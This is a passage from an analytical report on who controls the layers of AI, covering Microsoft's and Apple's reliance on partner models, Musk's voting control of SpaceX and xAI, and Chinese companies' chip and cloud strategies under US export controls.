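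The same agreement is also the best evidence of the limits of filling a layer by contract. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until OpenAI had grown strong enough to renegotiate them. Other clouds can now sell the OpenAI models that had distinguished Azure, and Amazon owns part of OpenAI. OpenAI also competes with Microsoft for business customers. Under the licence, OpenAI decides which models to build and in what order, whereas Google can ask its Gemini team for a small, cheap model for Search and decide how many chips to give the project.

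Nadella's argument also depends on OpenAI's researchers moving to Microsoft if their company collapsed, but they could as easily go to Google or Anthropic. Rights to existing technology would have kept Microsoft's products running for some time but would not have guaranteed it the next model.

Whether a company needs to own a model or can rely on a contract depends largely on whether models remain similar. If several are about equally good, a company that loses one partner can sign with another, and owning a model adds little except a better margin. If one laboratory pulls far ahead, perhaps because its AI has begun to do most of its research, it will have strong reason to keep its best system for itself. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI offers some protection because it covers new models until 2032. But Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would matter most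 in such a race, were due to end by 2030 under the October terms, or earlier if the expert panel confirmed AGI. A court could award damages for a broken contract, but the case might take longer than the laboratory needed to secure its lead.

A partner's model is a poorer substitute for an in-house one when a company seeks political power. A company that wanted its assistant to favour a candidate or help it watch its critics could order its own model team to make the change. With a partner's model, it would have to get the laboratory's agreement or make the change itself, and the laboratory's staff might notice and object. Microsoft's licence weakens this safeguard because Microsoft already holds the weights and the code for adapting them. Amazon's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI do not by themselves give it the weights or the code.

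## Apple, which holds the device but not the model

Apple also relies on a partner's model, but unlike Microsoft and Amazon, it has no cloud business to offer in return. It does make the device its customers use, so it is a good test of whether distribution alone gives a company power.

### What Apple holds

In January 2026 Apple had more than 2.5 billion active devices, up from 2.35 billion a year earlier, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reaches 2.5 Billion Active Devices* (2026). John Ternus, who became chief executive in September, still gave the figure as "more than 2.5 billion" in November. Apple has fewer users than devices because many customers own several. Customers pay for over 1.5 billion subscriptions, according to TheWrap's *Apple Services Hit All-Time High of Over $31 Billion*.

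Apple designs the main chips in these devices, although TSMC makes them. It also writes the six operating systems and runs the App Store, so it decides which apps iPhone owners can easily install, what those apps may do, and which assistant comes with the phone. That assistant, Siri, receives about 1.5 billion requests a day.

In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute to handle requests too hard for a phone. It originally consisted only of servers in Apple's data centres, running on Apple's own chips. The servers are supposed to keep nothing after handling a request. No engineer, even at Apple, should have special access to look inside them, and nobody should be able to single out one person's requests. Outside researchers can inspect the software to check these promises. Other companies cannot rent Private Cloud Compute.

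### How its models fell behind

Apple announced a more personal Siri in 2024 and planned to release it in 2025, but then admitted that it was "going to take us longer than we thought". In May 2026 it agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American lawsuit over the delay. Apple had its own models, but they were not good enough for the assistant it had advertised.

Relying on a partner also let Apple avoid most of its competitors' AI spending, at least for a time. In the quarter to September 2026, Apple generated $28 billion in cash from its operations and returned the same amount to shareholders, according to Apple (2026).

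### The Gemini agreement

On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" in which Apple's next models would build on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. In their joint statement (Google, 2026), Apple called Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its models. The companies did not disclose the price, the contract's length or how they would divide the work.

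Bloomberg had reported that Apple and Google were discussing a price of about $1 billion a year, but Search Engine Journal's *Apple Selects Google’s Gemini For New AI-Powered Siri* noted that nobody had confirmed this figure for the final agreement. It would be about 0.2 per cent of Apple's annual revenue, or 40 cents per active device. Alphabet spent about $1 billion on buildings and equipment every two days in the third quarter of 2026. The reported price may not include all the computing. In November Apple told investors that the cloud costs of the new Siri, along with more expensive memory, would reduce Apple's profit margin, according to Mynavi News' *Apple 7〜9月期は12％増収、iPhone・Macがけん引 年末商戦期の見通しは予想下回る* (2026).

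In June, Apple described five models that it had "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

| Model | Purpose | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Everyday tasks | Apple devices |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Speech, dictation and images | Apple's most capable devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | General requests | Apple's chips in Private Cloud Compute |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Making and editing pictures | Apple's chips in Private Cloud Compute |
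| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and using tools | Nvidia's chips in Google's cloud |

AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion weights, which would normally all have to fit in a phone's working memory. Apple instead keeps them in the phone's slower storage and loads 1 to 4 billion into memory, depending on the request. Google cannot interrupt a model that runs this way, because the weights are already on the phone.

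Apple reportedly tried to run the most capable model, a modified version of Gemini, on its own servers but found it too slow (MacRumors, *Apple's Overhauled Siri Will Reportedly Run on Nvidia's Blackwell Chips*, 2026). Apple then extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. The January statement had promised that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute, which remained true only because of this extension.

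Google has confirmed that it receives no Apple user data under the agreement, according to AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data in new Siri deal* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Nvidia's chips protect the data while they process it, and that an Apple device will send a request only to software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, so that nobody can secretly add another. Apple introduced these protections gradually over the summer, so the earliest test versions did not have all of them. Google presumably still knows how many machines Apple is using.

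Outsiders know less about what Apple received from Google. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, stressed that Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google deploys in its own products, according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). MacStories, a website about Apple products, took the technical description to mean that Apple had trained its own models and refined them with data from Google's best ones. But it also guessed that Apple's server models were based on particular versions of Gemini. Apple could continue alone more easily if it only trained its models on Gemini's output than if they are altered copies of Gemini. Apple's description does not make clear whether it could keep using the models after the agreement ended. Apple trained them on TPUs, so it would then need another source of computing to train their successors.

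The new assistant, Siri AI, can search a person's emails, messages and photos, answer questions using the web and act in apps, as Shrivastava (2026) explained in *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech*. Apple released it with iOS 27, its latest iPhone operating system, on 14 September. In early November it was still a test version and was unavailable in Germany, a delay that mobiFlip's *Apple* (2026) linked to a dispute between Apple and the European Union. Apple has also begun testing a daily limit on free requests that need a server, with paid upgrades.

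### The case for the owner of the device

One argument that Apple is the stronger party is that it had a choice of suppliers. Bloomberg reported that Apple chose Google over Anthropic largely on financial terms, which suggests that both models were good enough. Siri can also pass some questions to ChatGPT, with the user's consent, under an agreement with OpenAI that Apple left unchanged.

The value of the second-best offer limits what the best supplier can charge. Suppose Google's model is worth $4 billion a year to Apple and Anthropic's is worth $3.5 billion, and Anthropic would charge $1 billion. Apple would gain $2.5 billion by choosing Anthropic, so Google could charge at most $1.5 billion. If Anthropic's model were worth only $2 billion, Apple would gain $1 billion from it at the same price, and Google could charge up to $3 billion. Apple's bargaining power therefore depends on having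 at least two suppliers of similar quality.

Apple also keeps the customer relationship. People talk to Siri and pay Apple for extra use, and their requests do not help Google improve Gemini or sell advertisements. If Apple switched to another model supplier, many users might not notice.

Apple's sales have not suffered from its weak position in AI. iPhone revenue rose by 17 per cent in the quarter to September, to $57.6 billion, and the number of active Apple devices reached a record. Siri AI was available for only the last two weeks of that quarter, so it can explain little of the growth. The two-year delay led to some embarrassment and a settlement worth less than five hours of Apple's revenue.

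Apple could probably manage for a while without Google's data centres. In Apple's tests, AFM 3 Cloud Pro improved satisfaction with written answers by only about 10 per cent over AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on Apple's chips. The tests used Apple's own graders and did not compare its models with competitors'. They are also weak evidence of how the models perform on long tasks that require several tools, the main reason for having the Pro model.

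### How an assistant could take the customer

The opposing argument is that Apple's hold on its customers depends on people opening apps. Someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a trip, compare trains and buy the tickets may never open the train company's app, or care which phone sent the request. If ChatGPT also remembers their preferences and past conversations, changing assistants could become harder than changing phones. Apple would then be selling a screen for someone else's service, and a competitor's phone could replace it.

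Some agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, already run in data centres instead of on the user's device, as Adnkronos' *Siri AI, la svolta agentica potrebbe arrivare con iOS 28* described. Apple can restrict what an app does on an iPhone, but it has little control over what an agent does on a remote computer.

Siri is behind Google's assistant at carrying out tasks for users. In December 2026 Apple was due to let it complete several steps in Apple's own apps, such as finding, cropping and emailing a photo, with other companies' apps to follow in 2027. A more general agent that can browse the web and choose its own tools is unlikely before the end of 2027, according to *Apple может отстать от Google на год в гонке ИИ-ассистентов*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Google already offers such features on its Pixel 11 Pro phones. Google supplies Apple's model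 but also sells a competing phone with a more capable assistant, so it has a reason to keep its best work for itself.

Apple may also have fewer alternatives than it appears to. Few companies can supply a model good enough for billions of devices, and those that can all want a direct relationship with the user. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own iPhone app. Google also puts its own frontier models first when computing capacity is scarce, so Apple would have to rely on its contract to protect its share of that capacity.

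Apple has an important advantage in building an agent because it controls the operating system. Developers can list the actions their apps allow, and Siri can then call them directly. An outside agent often has to look at a picture of the screen, work out where the button is, press it, and look again. This takes more computing and allows more mistakes. Apple could also refuse outside agents the access it gives Siri, but users who like ChatGPT might resent that, and competition authorities might forbid it, as the European Commission did when Meta kept rival assistants off WhatsApp.

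### What would decide it

Both arguments may be right, because they concern different relationships. Apple appears stronger than any one supplier because it can play them against each other. It could still lose ground to the suppliers as a group if people come to prefer the suppliers' assistants to Siri and use them on any device.

Who pays whom is one sign of whether Apple or its AI supplier has more power. Apple reportedly pays Google for Gemini, while Google has for years paid Apple far more to be the default search engine on its devices. Google earns advertising money when an iPhone owner searches, but none when the same person asks Siri AI a question, so it has no comparable reason to pay for a place in Siri. The difference in payments therefore does not prove that Apple has lost power by moving into AI. An AI company paying for a place in Siri would be a clearer sign that distribution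 gives Apple power. If Apple's payments rose sharply at renewal although its use had not grown, that would suggest the supplier had the stronger position.

Another question is which company could leave the deal first. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple was already paying Google to build a custom model, and Siri AI reached the public ten months later. Replacing Google might therefore take Apple most of a year, or less if it has kept a second supplier ready. If the reported price is right, leaving would reduce Google's revenue by only about 0.2 per cent, but it would also give OpenAI or Anthropic a chance to take its place on the iPhone. The strongest evidence that Apple has the better position would be if it changed suppliers and people kept using Siri as before.

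The number of requests Siri receives is less useful, because setting a timer counts the same as planning a holiday. A better measure would be which assistant iPhone owners use for tasks that involve money or several apps, and whether they keep using it when they buy a new phone. Kevan Parekh, Apple's finance chief, told investors that AI would encourage people to upgrade their devices and switch from other brands. If heavy users of ChatGPT or Gemini instead left the iPhone more often than other customers, Apple would be losing its hold on them even while its total sales were still growing.

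## Musk's companies and control by one founder

Elon Musk holds more than four-fifths of the votes at SpaceX, so only he could replace its board. At Apple, shareholders could replace the board if enough of them disliked the Gemini agreement. Two companies with the same chips, data centres and number of users can differ greatly in how many people have to agree before the company cuts off a customer or changes what its chatbot tells voters.

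### How the companies came together

| Date | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | xAI buys X | The social network once called Twitter |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | The Grok models, X and the Colossus data centres |
| June 2026 | SpaceX sells shares to the public | About $75 billion, at the planned price |
| August 2026 | SpaceX buys Cursor | A popular programming tool |
| October 2026 | Committees discuss a merger with Tesla | Possibly cars, batteries, robots and chip designers |

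Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in the first two deals. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, accounts for them as transactions between companies "under common control". The xAI deal valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026).

Tesla is still a separate company, but SpaceX and xAI bought about $650 million of goods and services from it in 2025, mostly large batteries, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*.

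### What SpaceX holds in each layer

SpaceX is strongest in cloud computing. Its Colossus and Colossus II data centres, in the Memphis area, had a combined computing power of about 1 gigawatt in the spring. By the end of September SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*. SpaceX brought the first part of Colossus into service in 122 days, which its prospectus compares with about two years for a typical new data centre. The comparison favours SpaceX because it started with an existing factory building.

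SpaceX fails the tests of self-supply and independence in chips because its data centres run on Nvidia's processors. SpaceX designs chips for its satellites and Tesla designs them for its cars and robots, but other companies manufacture them. In March 2026 the two announced Terafab, a joint chip-making project, and Intel joined in April. The long-term goal is to make one terawatt of computing hardware a year, almost 600 times what SpaceX had in September. If Terafab succeeded, Musk would no longer depend on either TSMC or Nvidia, which even Google has not achieved, though he would probably still need ASML's machines. As of June, the partners had agreed only on a general framework, with no budget or timetable for any particular plant.

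Grok gives SpaceX its own AI model, but there is less evidence that others depend on it. Sriram (2026) wrote in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had overshadowed Grok. When OpenAI threatened to stop supplying Cursor, SpaceX itself negotiated to keep OpenAI's models, although it could have relied on Grok.

SpaceX reaches consumers through X, whose users write about 350 million posts a day. Those users are an audience for Grok, and their posts are a source of fresh text for it. Most people open X on a phone, however, where Apple or Google controls the operating system and app store.

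Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, fits none of the four layers well. It had 13.6 million consumer subscribers at the end of September, and they can use ChatGPT as easily as Grok. SpaceX could use Starlink to promote Grok, but the service matters more as a connection for people, ships and armies that have no good alternative.

### Renting computers to competitors

Musk's AI business earns most of its money from companies that compete with Grok. SpaceX had revenue of $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $7.56 billion from its AI division, now called Super Intelligence (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Sriram reported that most of that $7.56 billion came from renting out computing capacity. The customers include Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-weight models.

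One customer, called "Customer B" in SpaceX's quarterly filing, accounted for 34.5 per cent of the company's total revenue. It paid about $5 billion, up from about $1.5 billion in the second quarter, which made up two-thirds of the AI division's revenue. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*.

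Google reportedly pays about $920 million a month, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. If it had paid that rate for the whole third quarter, its payments and Anthropic's would have exceeded the division's revenue, so Google's monthly bill was probably still rising during the quarter.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has changed since it was signed. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, and after three months either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares those terms with the ones Anthropic disclosed in October, when it filed to sell its own shares. Under the October terms, payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month, and neither side could give notice before January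 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. Anthropic's commitments could total $120.5 billion by 2029, but SpaceX can count on only a small part of that because either side can end the agreements early.

Musk wrote on X in May that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's". A short term lets SpaceX take the chips back for Grok. It also gives Musk power over part of a competitor's business, since Anthropic would have about three months to replace hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Anthropic does have other suppliers, including Amazon and Google.

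Using the veto would be expensive for SpaceX, because Anthropic would be paying $3.1 billion a month. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the AI division's total revenue in the third quarter. If chips are still scarce in 2027, SpaceX could find new tenants and would have the stronger position. If there is a glut, Anthropic could leave or demand a lower price, and SpaceX would be left with the cost of the buildings. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in third-quarter capital spending on AI.

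Renting to competitors also makes Musk less dependent on Grok, because he earns money when businesses choose Claude, much as Alphabet does. But Alphabet also has a leading model, whereas SpaceX, as Sriram noted, currently looks more like a cloud company than an AI laboratory.

### Ten votes a share

Most large companies give each share one vote. A company with dual-class shares gives some shares more, usually those belonging to its founders, so that they can sell part of the company without giving up control. At SpaceX, Class A shares carry one vote and Class B shares carry ten. The public can buy only Class A. The prospectus gives the numbers expected after the share sale, in billions:

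| Holder | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, Class A | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Musk, Class B | 5.22 | 52.19 |
| Others, Class A | 6.53 | 6.53 |
| Others, Class B | 0.48 | 4.77 |
| Total | 13.08 | 64.34 |

Musk therefore has 6.07 billion of the 13.08 billion shares, or 46 per cent, but 53.04 billion of the 64.34 billion votes, or 82.4 per cent. The buyers of the new shares were due to pay $75 billion for 4.2 per cent of the company and less than 1 per cent of the votes.

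Musk's total includes 1.3 billion shares that he has not yet earned but can already vote. He keeps a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Without the unearned shares he would still have 78 per cent of the votes. Published figures differ partly because sources count different shares and partly because the number of shares changes. investingLive (2026) gave 85.1 per cent from SpaceX's May filing. The Financial Times put the figure at about 84 per cent in November, according to *Meet The Five Insiders Negotiating A $3.5 Trillion Tesla-SpaceX Mega-Merger Deal* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

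SpaceX can buy very large companies with Class A shares while barely weakening Musk's control. It agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in these shares. At the price planned for the share sale, that would be 444 million shares, which would lower Musk's voting power from 82.4 to 81.9 per cent.

Other rules protect Musk's position even if his voting power falls. Class B holders elect 51 per cent of the directors as long as any Class B shares exist, and only they can remove him as chairman or chief executive. In June 2026 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" (CII 2026).

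Other technology founders have similar arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 per cent of Meta's votes with about 13 per cent of its shares, according to Meta's 2025 proxy statement. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes. Neither has a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed. No shareholder has close to a majority at Microsoft, Amazon, Apple or Nvidia.

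### What a merger with Tesla would change

Each Tesla share carries one vote, and Musk has only about 20 per cent of the votes. Tesla is therefore the only large company in the group where other shareholders can outvote him.

On SpaceX's earnings call in October, Musk disclosed that SpaceX and Tesla had set up committees of independent directors to consider a merger, and said he could not take part because he had a conflict of interest. Singh, in *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*, named the five directors in charge, three from Tesla and two from SpaceX. All five have long-standing ties to Musk, according to Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla*, which relayed a Financial Times report. One of the newspaper's sources thought it naive to imagine a deal being made without him. Neither company had announced terms by 30 November, but Pritchard (2026), in *SpaceX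 and Tesla Near a Merger*, reported that the Wall Street Journal expected they could agree on an all-share deal by the end of the year.

Tesla's approval would require votes in favour from more than half of all its shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If Musk's 20 per cent counts, he needs more than 30 of the remaining 80 per cent. If the owners of a quarter of those remaining shares did not vote, he would need more than half of the 60 per cent that did, and he could lose.

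A merger with SpaceX would greatly increase Musk's power over Tesla. IBTimes Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger* put SpaceX's value at about $2 trillion and Tesla's at about $1.5 trillion. If SpaceX bought Tesla at those values and paid in Class A shares, it would issue about 9.8 billion new shares, based on the June share count, and Musk would receive a fifth of them. He would own about 35 per cent of the merged company and have 74 per cent of its votes. Tesla's other shareholders now have 80 per cent of Tesla's votes and would have about 11 per cent of the merged company's.

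If the merged company gave every share one vote, Musk would have 35 per cent of the votes, and the other shareholders could outvote him. The share structure may therefore matter more than the price to anyone worried about control.

### Rockets, satellites and politics

SpaceX's strongest chokepoint is space launch, which is outside AI. In 2025 it launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the American government's main programme for national security launches, and all five American flights that took crew or cargo to the International Space Station. Since 2023 its rockets have carried more than 80 per cent of the mass sent to orbit worldwide each year. In the second quarter of 2026 it won more than $6 billion of American contracts for Starshield, the government version of its satellite network, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

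Ukraine's armed forces have relied on Starlink since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That year Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch the service on around Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His reason may have been good, but a private citizen made a decision that a government would normally make.

SpaceX once needed the American government nearly as much as the government needed SpaceX, so neither could cut off the other without seriously harming itself. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours.

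The computing business is making SpaceX less dependent on government revenue. Government agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. Their share may have been 16.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, if they are the other large customer in the company's filing, as Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) suggests. Musk expects NASA to account for less than 5 per cent of revenue this year. The government's dependence on SpaceX has changed much less, because it still has no quick replacement for the company's rockets.

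Federal election records show that Musk also spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help elect Trump. He then served as a senior adviser to the president. In 2025 he and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, but their candidate lost by about ten points.

This was Musk's own money, so giving SpaceX's other shareholders more votes would not have prevented it. But his companies and his politics can support each other. X reaches voters, his wealth depends largely on SpaceX and Tesla, and officials who regulate the companies may owe their jobs to politicians he helped elect.

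### One founder or many owners

Hadshar's argument about consent applies to Musk's companies. A Microsoft chief executive who cut off a foreign army or tilted a chatbot before an election, without a good legal reason, could lose the job, but Musk could be removed only with his own votes. A company with dispersed shareholders is also easier to predict, because they mostly want profits. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022 after trying to back out. Within a year the investment firm Fidelity had marked down its stake by 65 per cent, but no outside shareholder could make him change course.

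A larger company, however, can do more harm with a smaller change. Google's AI summaries reach far more people than Grok does. Having many owners also offers little protection if a harmful choice is profitable or a government demands it. A founder with secure control can refuse shareholders or a government more easily than a hired manager can. Control by one person therefore makes both very good and very bad decisions more likely. People who worry about an irreversible loss of power have reason to care more about the bad ones, so on this point they are right to worry more about a founder than about an equally powerful company with many owners. But SpaceX's reach in AI does not equal Alphabet's, and Alphabet also has controlling founders.

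How much Musk's control matters depends on who can still stop him. Directors are a weak check at SpaceX because he chooses them, though the Tesla committee could refuse a bad price. Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a struggling solar company that Musk chaired, gives the committee a reason to be careful. Shareholders sued, and the other directors paid $60 million to settle, although a Delaware court eventually found the deal fair.

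SpaceX has made it much harder for shareholders to sue its directors on the company's behalf. It is now a Texas company, and its bylaws require those suing to hold at least 3 per cent of the shares, alone or as a group. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the planned offering price, and buyers of 70 per cent of the shares on sale in June would have had to act together to reach it. Shareholders who meet the threshold must still prove fraud, intentional misconduct or something similarly serious.

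Lenders may become more important. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported that SpaceX had about $100 billion in cash and securities in August but planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on buildings and equipment in the fourth quarter alone. Gerut cites forecasts that its debt will reach $350 billion in 2029. Creditors owed that much can set conditions, but they care about repayment and would have little reason to object to a biased chatbot.

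Regulators have the strongest legal powers. SpaceX needs launch licences from the Federal Aviation Administration, radio spectrum from the Federal Communications Commission and permission from each country where it sells Starlink. Singh reported that SpaceX's defence contracts and Tesla's dependence on China could also complicate a merger, and Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress. But grounding SpaceX's rockets would also ground most of the US government's own launches, so regulators can use their powers more easily against a merger than against a company whose services the government already needs.

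## Chinese companies that hold several layers

The online-shopping group Alibaba now has a business in all four layers of AI, and several Chinese competitors come close. The Chinese government has been much more willing than the American one to overrule a powerful founder. In 2020 it stopped Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, from listing his payments company, Ant Group, on the stock market, and he later gave up control of it.

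| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Main route to users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Zhenwu, from its T-Head unit | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen | Taobao, Qwen app | Supply of chips |
| Huawei | Ascend | Huawei Cloud | Pangu | Phones running HarmonyOS | Models |
| Baidu | Kunlun | Baidu AI Cloud | Ernie | Search, Baidu app | Falling advertising revenue |
| ByteDance | In development | Volcano Engine | Doubao | Douyin, Doubao app | Chips |
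| Tencent | Small in-house effort | Tencent Cloud | Hunyuan | WeChat | Chips |

### Alibaba, the nearest to Alphabet

Alibaba's cloud and chip business brought in 61 billion yuan (about $9 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, 53 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Google Cloud brought in more than three times as much, but Alibaba leads in China. It had 38.1 per cent of the country's AI cloud market in 2025, according to an outside estimate cited in its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026).

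Alibaba's T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, and more than 60 per cent of them served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. Other companies therefore depend on Alibaba's chips, as they do on Google's, but on a much smaller scale. Epoch AI put Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, and T-Head's total would be about an eighth of that even if each of its chips matched an H100, which is doubtful.

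For consumer distribution, Alibaba has online shops, while Google has a phone operating system and a search engine. By the summer, 250 million people had used the Qwen app's AI features to shop on Alibaba's sites or use its other services. Alibaba also owns about a third of Ant, whose Alipay app handles payments. An assistant that can choose, order and pay for a product within one group of companies has an advantage that Gemini mostly lacks, although the Qwen app runs on other companies' phones.

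Alibaba's shopping businesses pay for much of its AI, as advertising does at Alphabet. In the June quarter, they made a profit of 39.7 billion yuan, while the company's model laboratories and AI apps lost 13.9 billion on revenue of 3.3 billion. Spending on data centres has also made Alibaba's cash flow negative. The shortfall was 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, or 13 per cent of revenue, compared with about 7 per cent at Alphabet.

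### Huawei, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent

Huawei has already lost access to key outside suppliers. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist in 2019, and Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. The following year, a stricter American rule forced TSMC to stop making Huawei's chips. Huawei replaced Google's software with its own HarmonyOS and moved production to SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker. It is now the only one of the five with its own phone operating system, and it also sells AI chips to the others.

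Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He gave no sales figures, as Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* noted, but the claim is plausible. Nvidia told investors that H200 chip sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, or under $900 million, in the quarter to July. Huawei's weakest layer is its models. Huawei has aimed Pangu mainly at industries such as mining and weather forecasting, and many customers use its chips to run other developers' models, including DeepSeek's.

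Baidu has all four layers on a smaller scale. Its results show what could happen to Google if AI answers replaced search advertising faster than new revenue arrived. Baidu (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026 its online advertising revenue fell by 22 per cent, or 3.4 billion yuan, while revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose by 94 per cent, or 4 billion yuan. The cloud growth made up for the lost advertising revenue, but operating profit was only 2 per cent of total revenue. Baidu blamed the advertising decline partly on the economy and competition, and also on its own decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of advertising for now. Its audience has held up better than its income, and the Baidu app still has 604 million monthly users.

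ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, has one of China's most popular assistants, Doubao, but still buys most of its chips. In December 2025 it tried to get closer to users by putting Doubao on a ZTE phone, where the assistant could operate other companies' apps. Users soon reported that WeChat was logging them out, and ByteDance removed Doubao's ability to control WeChat. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said its ordinary security checks might have caused the logouts.

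Tencent probably has the strongest distribution of the five because its WeChat app has about 1.4 billion users, who message friends, pay bills and book taxis in it. Tencent's own Hunyuan models have been less successful, and in 2025 it added DeepSeek's model to its chatbot and to WeChat's search. Apple needed an agreement with Google to fill the same gap in its models, but Tencent didn't need one with DeepSeek because it could download the weights.

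Alibaba is the closest match for Alphabet because it has a large business in every layer. Huawei is harder for foreigners to stop because it controls both the device and the chip and has already lost most of its foreign suppliers.

### Why they make their own chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since. A Chinese cloud company planning a data centre could not know whether the US government would let Nvidia supply it. Xu argues for using Chinese chips, saying they are less powerful than imported ones but certain to be available.

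Beijing has also pushed Chinese companies away from Nvidia. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. When the Trump administration later permitted sales of the more powerful H200, Chinese officials were already encouraging companies to buy local chips. The obvious local supplier is Huawei, but it cannot make enough chips for everyone, and it competes with Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing. Designing their own chips lets these companies avoid depending on a competitor.

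Holding several layers doesn't solve the problem of manufacturing. American rules stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies and keep ASML's best lithography machines out of China. Chinese factories therefore have to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. High-bandwidth memory may be harder still to replace. The United States bars its three suppliers from selling it to China, and no Chinese company can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei designs its own high-bandwidth memory but does not say who makes it. World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠* reported that stocks of foreign memory in China are running down. Factories could end up with finished processors and no memory to pair with them.

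### What the shortage does to the rest of the business

Alibaba has started to train the next generation of Qwen on its own chips. Chief executive Eddie Wu expects these chips to handle the largest training runs by early 2027 and to make up most of the company's new AI chips after 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). T-Head's best chips will go first to Alibaba's own models and a few close partners. Alibaba will also buy other makers' chips to run finished models.

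Outside customers will have to wait, much as they do at Google. Wu's target for cloud growth in the year from April 2027 is 30 to 45 per cent, below the latest 53 per cent. He expects growth above 50 per cent to return only in the second half of 2028, as the supply of Chinese chips increases. Tencent had made a similar choice by late 2025. It told investors that it was spending less than planned because it could not get enough chips, and that it was using the chips it had for its own products before renting any out.

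Some Chinese companies avoided the shortage by renting Nvidia's chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the American government moved to stop this. Foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China will need an American licence, and existing suppliers have 90 days to get one, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so ByteDance can keep using rented chips to choose videos but may lose access to them for training Doubao.

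It is uncertain how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. Nvidia had already told data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from companies outside China, but Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* described the effect of that limit as unclear.

The shortage also keeps Chinese chip makers mostly in their home market. Huawei has explored sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but Xu says it plans no large exports while Chinese demand exceeds what it can make. Until supply catches up, few foreign businesses will come to depend on Ascend.

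### Models that anyone can download

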